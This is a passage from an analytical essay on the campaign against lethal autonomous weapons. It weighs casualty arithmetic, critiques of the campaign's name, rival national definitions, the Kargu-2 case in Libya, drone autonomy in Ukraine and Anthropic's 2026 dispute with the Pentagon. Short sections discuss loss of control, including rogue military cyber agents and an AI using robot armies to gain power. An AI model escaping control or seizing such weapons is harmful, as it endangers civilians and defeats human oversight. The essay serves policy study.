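The 10 per cent is an assumption. Aguirre gives reasons to expect some increase, but no evidence for its size. A sceptical reader replied under the post that wars involving states kill about 87,000 people a year, and that if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives in three decades. With the lowest figures in Aguirre's ranges, the weapons would have to raise the chance of nuclear war by 13 per cent to cancel out that saving. With middling figures, a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and 4 billion deaths, a rise of less than 0.2 per cent would be enough. So Aguirre could be far off about the 10 per cent and still be right that the weapons cause more deaths than they prevent, but only if they make nuclear war more likely,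 which the calculation assumes.

The sum also fits Aguirre's policy badly. A nuclear war would most plausibly start from a clash between the aircraft, ships or submarines of major powers, but the weapons he would prohibit first are small drones that hunt people. A compromise that Russell describes has the same limitation. Advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed it at Tegmark's house in late 2019. It would set a minimum size for the weapons, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. The minimum would rule out swarms of tiny drones but leave the great powers their autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thought the compromise better than nothing, but disliked conceding that machines may decide whom to kill.

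### Objections from within the AI safety camp

Kyle Bogosian, a former field artilleryman, had already told effective altruists not to campaign against these weapons. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (Bogosian, 2017), he argues that soldiers do not weigh each killing in moral terms either. They follow rules of engagement, and an artillery strike involves so many people that no one person decides on it. He disclosed that he had begun work on a research proposal for the US Army, and said the work had not changed his opinions.

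Most of his case is about consequences. Governments may go to war more readily if they risk only machines, but the same is true of remotely controlled vehicles, which hardly anyone wants to ban. In a student paper, he had calculated that robots would increase total casualties only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thought robots could either increase or reduce casualties, and would do more harm in wars of foreign intervention. He takes the opposite view to Aguirre on escalation, arguing that a clash between machines should be easier to settle because a country can accept compensation for a destroyed machine but not for dead soldiers.

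One reader replied to Bogosian by citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped push American share prices down by around a tenth within minutes. Automated weapons might make fewer small mistakes than soldiers but occasionally make an enormous one together. Bogosian replied that this would require armies to automate high command as well as individual weapons. His point about compensation is good, but it assumes that the machines would stop fighting long enough for diplomats to meet. Scharre, who still considers a total ban unrealistic, has since proposed "circuit breakers" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, borrowing the term from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too fast.

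Bogosian also doubts that the weapons matter much to the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Such a system would have many other ways to gain power, so removing one kind of weapon would give little protection. He sees a benefit in military AI, because armies will have to test their systems strictly and civilian developers could learn from that.

Alexey Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, cites Bogosian for the view that the weapons are a distraction from superintelligence, although Bogosian's post does not use the word "distraction". Turchin concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to cause extinction, and he puts the chance at about 1 per cent. The estimate depends on a long chain of conditions, including that AGI arrives late and that defences lag behind. He thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation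 in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. He adds that if large robot armies already existed, an AI would not need to be superintelligent to do terrible damage with them. On this view the two dangers are connected, and he praises the campaign for drawing attention to one of them.

Other critics in the same community focused on the remedy, complaining that FLI had campaigned for regulation without first showing that any workable rule would do good. They doubted, as Article 36 had, that a human in the loop who only presses a button would change much. They also worried that a bad treaty might lose the AI safety camp trust it would need later, when it asked for rules on advanced AI. Aguirre replied that the better comparison was the ban on biological weapons, which has left the biotechnology industry healthy, and that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons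 whether or not anyone campaigns. He is right that leaving things alone is also a policy, but he wrote before any government had agreed on a text, and the critics' question about what the rule would say remains open.

FLI's own record shows little sign of distraction. After making "Slaughterbots", it collected tens of thousands of signatures for a pause in AI development, and far more for a prohibition on superintelligence.

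### Loss of control

Campaigners on the ethical side have mostly avoided talking about machines that turn on their makers. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, begins Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) by saying that people tend to picture the Terminator, whereas he means any weapon that automatically selects and attacks targets without human supervision. He does discuss mass killing, as in his August 2015 Scientific American essay supporting the FLI letter, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The two camps had therefore shared that argument from early on, but Asaro left out the argument about AI escaping control.

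Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think that this omission matters. They argue that military ethicists have concentrated on physical weapons and on questions such as responsibility, and have neglected loss of control, while AI safety researchers discuss it too vaguely to guide policy. They do not expect a rogue tank or drone to cause a catastrophe, because it will run out of fuel and ammunition, and they compare it to an industrial accident. They worry instead about autonomous software that attacks computer networks, because that software doesn't have these limits.

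This partly supports Asaro. If a rogue weapon is like an industrial accident, a campaign about physical weapons loses little by leaving Skynet out. The comparison works less well for thousands of weapons running the same faulty software, or for two automated forces that provoke each other. The same point also suggests that the Geneva talks largely leave out what the AI safety camp fears most. Aguirre, too, set cyberweapons aside as a separate issue.

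### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Bogosian observed in 2017 that armies were adopting AI developed mainly by universities and technology companies. That gives the companies some say over its military use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and presents AI safety as its mission, tried to exercise that influence in 2026 by seeking assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

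Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but allowed that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His objection is narrower than that of the 2018 pledge, whose signers said that machines should never make the decision to kill. It is closest to the old legal question of whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and it will no longer apply if the models become reliable enough.

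The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the ruling survives, other companies will have learned that they can lose more than the contract by refusing this kind of work.

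### Three cases

Suppose a machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier and lawfully kills him. Many in the AI ethics camp would still object. Heyns would ask whether any person had deliberated about the attack, and Sparrow would ask who would have been responsible if it had gone wrong. One lawful killing adds little to a calculation of expected deaths, and Bogosian considers it no worse than an artillery strike. Aguirre disagrees and calls handing over the decision "a deep moral error", though he ranks it below the danger of a major war. In one respect, an accurate machine should worry the AI safety camp more than an inaccurate one, because rivals will hurry to copy a weapon that works.

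Hardly anyone in either camp objects to a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles. Russell calls such systems "autonomous but not lethal", which is true as long as there is nobody aboard the targets. The AI ethics camp would want the ship's crew to understand the gun and limit its use. The AI safety camp also worries about much larger systems. A shield that could stop most nuclear missiles would kill nobody, but Aguirre points out that it could upset deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could strike back.

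The AI safety camp's worst case is a drone swarm that a person orders to kill thousands. Having a human give the order doesn't make this safer, since that person is the danger. The case is less distinctive for the AI ethics camp, because there is somebody to blame, and an order to massacre civilians is already a war crime with any weapon. Meaningful human control would still help, for a reason that its inventors did not stress. If people have to examine and start each attack, a thousand separate attacks need a great many operators, so the killer would again need something like an army. A dictator would ignore the rule, so its value would depend on whether it kept armies and manufacturers from building swarms that need no operators.

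## Does the name mislead? Wording, definitions and real weapons

Critics complain that the phrase "killer robots" frightens people, makes a serious subject sound silly, hides other military uses of AI, and has raised a lot of alarm without producing a treaty. Researchers have directly tested only the first complaint. The others are harder to judge, partly because governments have never fully agreed on which weapons the phrase covers.

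### Fear and ridicule

Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes just before the campaign's launch in 2013, accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify hard legal, moral and technical questions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who hopes machines will fight more lawfully than soldiers, told the first Geneva meeting in 2014 that the coalition relied on "pathos" and "hype". Another expert at that meeting opened his slides with a picture from Terminator 2 and promised to be "objective" instead of demonising the weapons.

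The complaint that the name invites ridicule often comes from people who share the campaign's worries. When Charli Carpenter defended the phrase on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, a reader replied that "comic-book like language" would help opponents to belittle the issue, which is roughly what the slide from Terminator 2 did.

Carpenter collected the campaigners' answer in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Journalists had illustrated stories about military robots with the Terminator since at least 2007, so a duller name would not have kept the films out of the discussion. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, cited the Game of Thrones character Tyrion Lannister's advice to wear an insult as armour. A campaigner who mentions science fiction first can then drop it and talk about real weapons. Carpenter also observed that on the floor in Geneva, campaigners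 spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and the law, and only speakers who favoured the weapons brought up the films.

This is a good defence of the name as a way to get press coverage. It answers the complaint about ridicule less well, because in Carpenter's own example, opponents use the films to dismiss the campaign. They might have done so whatever the campaign was called, but the name made it easier.

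### What the experiments tested

Carpenter tested McNeal's claim in her 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans. Half of them read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". Another question asked about support for either "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording hardly changed the answers. Carpenter concluded that people find the weapons frightening under any name.

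With 500 people per wording, the survey could detect only fairly large effects. If about 55 per cent of each group opposed the weapons, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.062,

or about six percentage points. A phrase that raised opposition from 53 to 57 per cent would probably have gone unnoticed. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect, a survey of this size needs the effect to be about nine points. The result is still a problem for McNeal, because a scare tactic that works ought to move opinion by more than a few points. But respondents in both groups also learned that the weapons would choose their own targets. Somebody who sees only a headline may react more strongly to the name.

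Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in International Studies Quarterly in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority. Respondents listed the science-fiction films and shows they had seen, half before the weapons questions and half after. The label again made no significant difference, and neither did the order of the questions. But people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first.

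The 2018 article is probably not a second, independent test of the label. It describes a sample of 1,000 Americans who were split into groups that got the film questions in different orders, the same design Carpenter described in 2014 when writing about the 2013 survey. The finding about science-fiction fans comes from a small part of the sample, so it needs a larger study of its own.

Neither analysis examined diplomats or press coverage. Carpenter herself thought the name had affected the coverage, as the campaigners intended. Ridicule would do the most damage among officials who decide whether to take a proposal seriously, and a poll of the American public cannot measure its effect on them.

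### Other military AI and the missing treaty

American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets, and reports of civilian casualties followed. Software that recommends targets to officers is not an autonomous weapon, because people still order the strikes. A treaty on killer robots could therefore fail to cover it. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, Wyatt complains that the phrase draws attention to lethal machines and away from cyberweapons, decision aids and robots that carry supplies.

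*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined how far the public shares the campaign's concerns. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. For lethal and non-lethal uses alike, the AI either advised people, acted with a person involved in the decision, or acted alone.

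Support fell as uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs it because it is dangerous.

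The nine-country survey concludes that the "killer robots" frame captures only part of public opinion. That seems right, but the survey did not test whether the phrase causes people to overlook other military uses of AI. The results also give the campaign some support, since people in all nine countries distinguished the weapons it opposes from the rest of military AI. A campaign against all military uses of AI would be less popular, and its demand would be much less definite.

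Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, blame the campaign's alarming message for its failure to get a treaty. They call the problem "over-securitization", after the international relations term for presenting an issue as an urgent threat. In their account, the campaign attracted a growing range of supporters and deepened the public's sense of danger by simplifying a very complicated category of weapons and drawing on science fiction. They argue that this distorted the public's picture of the weapons and gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss the proposal. They contrast the campaign with the efforts against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, each of which states banned in much less than a decade. They do not oppose a ban on lethal autonomy, but suggest a quieter debate among experts, aimed at the minimum that everyone can accept.

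The comparison is imperfect because those weapons differ from autonomous ones in more than their public image. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the CCW, whereas the campaign on autonomous weapons has worked mostly within it, where powers that expect the weapons to be useful have a veto. That expectation could explain their resistance even if the campaign had chosen a bland name.

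The quieter approach has also partly been tried. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on a common text, which they adopted by consensus in September 2026. The November conference still put off the question of binding rules. This was not a clean test, because the campaign kept using its name throughout, but it gives little reason to think that a less frightening message would have produced a treaty.

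### Which weapons count?

The most influential definition comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, reissued in 2023, which describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks its own targets once activated. Campaigners used it as the starting point for their own definition, as Wyatt notes. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. By the first definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The American navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. In June 2026 the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, so the 2023 wording may change.

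Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more narrowly in 2011. An autonomous system had to understand "higher level intent and direction", and its individual actions might not be predictable. Even a drone that searched for targets and fired without approval would not count as autonomous. Ministers could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons and still build any weapon they were likely to want.

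China's 2018 definition is even narrower. Wyatt lists its five characteristics: the weapon carries a lethal payload, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. That April, China announced its support for a ban on using such weapons. It gave up very little, because few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, and the law of war already forbids weapons that cannot discriminate.

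The text that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 is much closer to the American definition. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes a June draft, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no help from an operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said shortly before the adoption that the final version should be read in terms of what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for.

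Delegates argued at length about an exception for weapons that a person sends against a specific target or group of targets. It was meant for "fire-and-forget" missiles, which home in on something a pilot has already picked. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had no such exception. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate, in which Ireland called the exception a loophole. The longer and further a weapon flies, the less reliable the operator's original judgement becomes. Bangladesh worried that "a specific group of targets" might let a weapon choose individual victims from a broad category. In den Bosch answered that the attackers must themselves have identified the group, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it finds the tanks itself, it still counts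 as autonomous.

They also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force, whereas Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war, which also protects people from injury and protects civilian property. As a compromise, the experts kept "lethal" in the name but included weapons that can be used only to injure people or destroy objects, so the definition is broader than the name "killer robots" suggests.

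The differences matter when the definitions are applied to three real weapons: a landmine, a ship's automatic anti-missile gun, and the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition (a drone that circles an area and destroys itself by striking a target). The Kargu-2 has two rows because people dispute what it can do. Most of the answers below follow from the wording of the definitions, since governments have rarely ruled on particular weapons.

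| Weapon | United States (2023) | Britain (2011) | China (2018) | CCW text (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, the directive exempts mines | No | No | Probably not |
| Ship's anti-missile gun on automatic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kargu-2, if it can find its own targets | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kargu-2, if an operator must choose each target | No, semi-autonomous | No | No | No |

The landmine comes closest to meeting the Chinese definition. It is lethal, nobody can control it or call it off once it is laid, and it will blow up a child as readily as a soldier. It fails to meet the definition only because it does not learn. The Phalanx fails several of the criteria; for example, its crew can override it.

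Experts also disagree about whether the Phalanx, an anti-missile gun, is an autonomous weapon. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, counts it and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons that select and engage targets. Solovyeva and Hynek leave out such systems because they follow a fixed script and aim at objects rather than people. Sari shows that the word "select" causes trouble because the operator picks a category of target and the machine finds a member of it, so both do some of the selecting. He would define the weapons by how the work is divided between the operator and the machine.

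Agreement has grown, however. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that China and Britain both welcomed the experts' report when the chair presented it a week later. Both had once proposed much narrower definitions. The report's definition is only a working one, which states may still change, and Turkey stated for the record that it creates no new obligations. Human Rights Watch complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the accompanying rules, for instance by removing references to predictability and reliability.

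A reader who hears "killer robot" will think of a machine that hunts people, but only some of the weapons covered by the broader definitions do that. The name misleads readers about the Phalanx, but it describes the Kargu-2 much better if that drone really can find its own targets.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The campaign's most famous case comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". When journalists noticed the passage that May, some headlines suggested that a drone had killed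 people without human orders for the first time.

The panel had not established that. It identified no strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and no person killed in such a strike. Its sentence about the retreat covers ordinary armed drones as well as loitering munitions, and "remotely engaged" suggests that operators controlled at least some of them. A weapon can also work without a data link because an operator has already picked the target, although the word "find" implies more than this. The panel's job was to document breaches of the embargo, so it needed to show that the drones had reached Libya, not who chose their targets.

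STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in denying it, and its advertising had stressed the drone's machine learning and image processing. But the denial is compatible with most of what the panel wrote. The Kargu-2 was very probably in Libya, and it may have been able to attack on its own, but there is no good public evidence that it did.

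### Drones in Ukraine

There is far more evidence from Ukraine, but people use "autonomous" for three different abilities. Jungherr and colleagues, for example, call autonomous drones "an important feature of the conflict" without saying which ability they mean.

Russia and Ukraine both jam radio links and satellite positioning, so engineers have built drones that navigate by comparing what their cameras see with stored images or maps. After its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones had lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. People had already decided what to attack. Cruise missiles have long steered themselves by the terrain below, and hardly anyone calls them killer robots.

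**Some drones home in on a target that a person has chosen.** A pilot marks a vehicle on the video screen, and the drone follows it and flies the last stretch alone, even if jamming cuts the link. The use of these drones in combat is also well documented. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The Pentagon would call these drones semi-autonomous, and the CCW's exception for specific targets should cover them. A person chooses whom to attack, although the drone could still hit the wrong target, for instance if it lost the vehicle behind a tree and picked up another one.

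The evidence that machines select their own targets is weaker. Bondar found in 2025 that full autonomy remained an aspiration and that people still made the decision to strike. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone called the V2U near the city of Sumy, and that it could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine had an interest in publicising this, and the claim describes the drone's abilities without establishing whether it chose the target in a particular attack. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2026 of "growing reports" that armies were already using autonomous weapons. The reports make it likely that some drones have selected their own targets in combat, but they do not show how often, or whether those targets were people.

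Better evidence will be hard to get. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a computer picked the truck. The difference may be entirely in the software, so an army could update a homing drone to select its own targets without changing anything an inspector could see from the outside.
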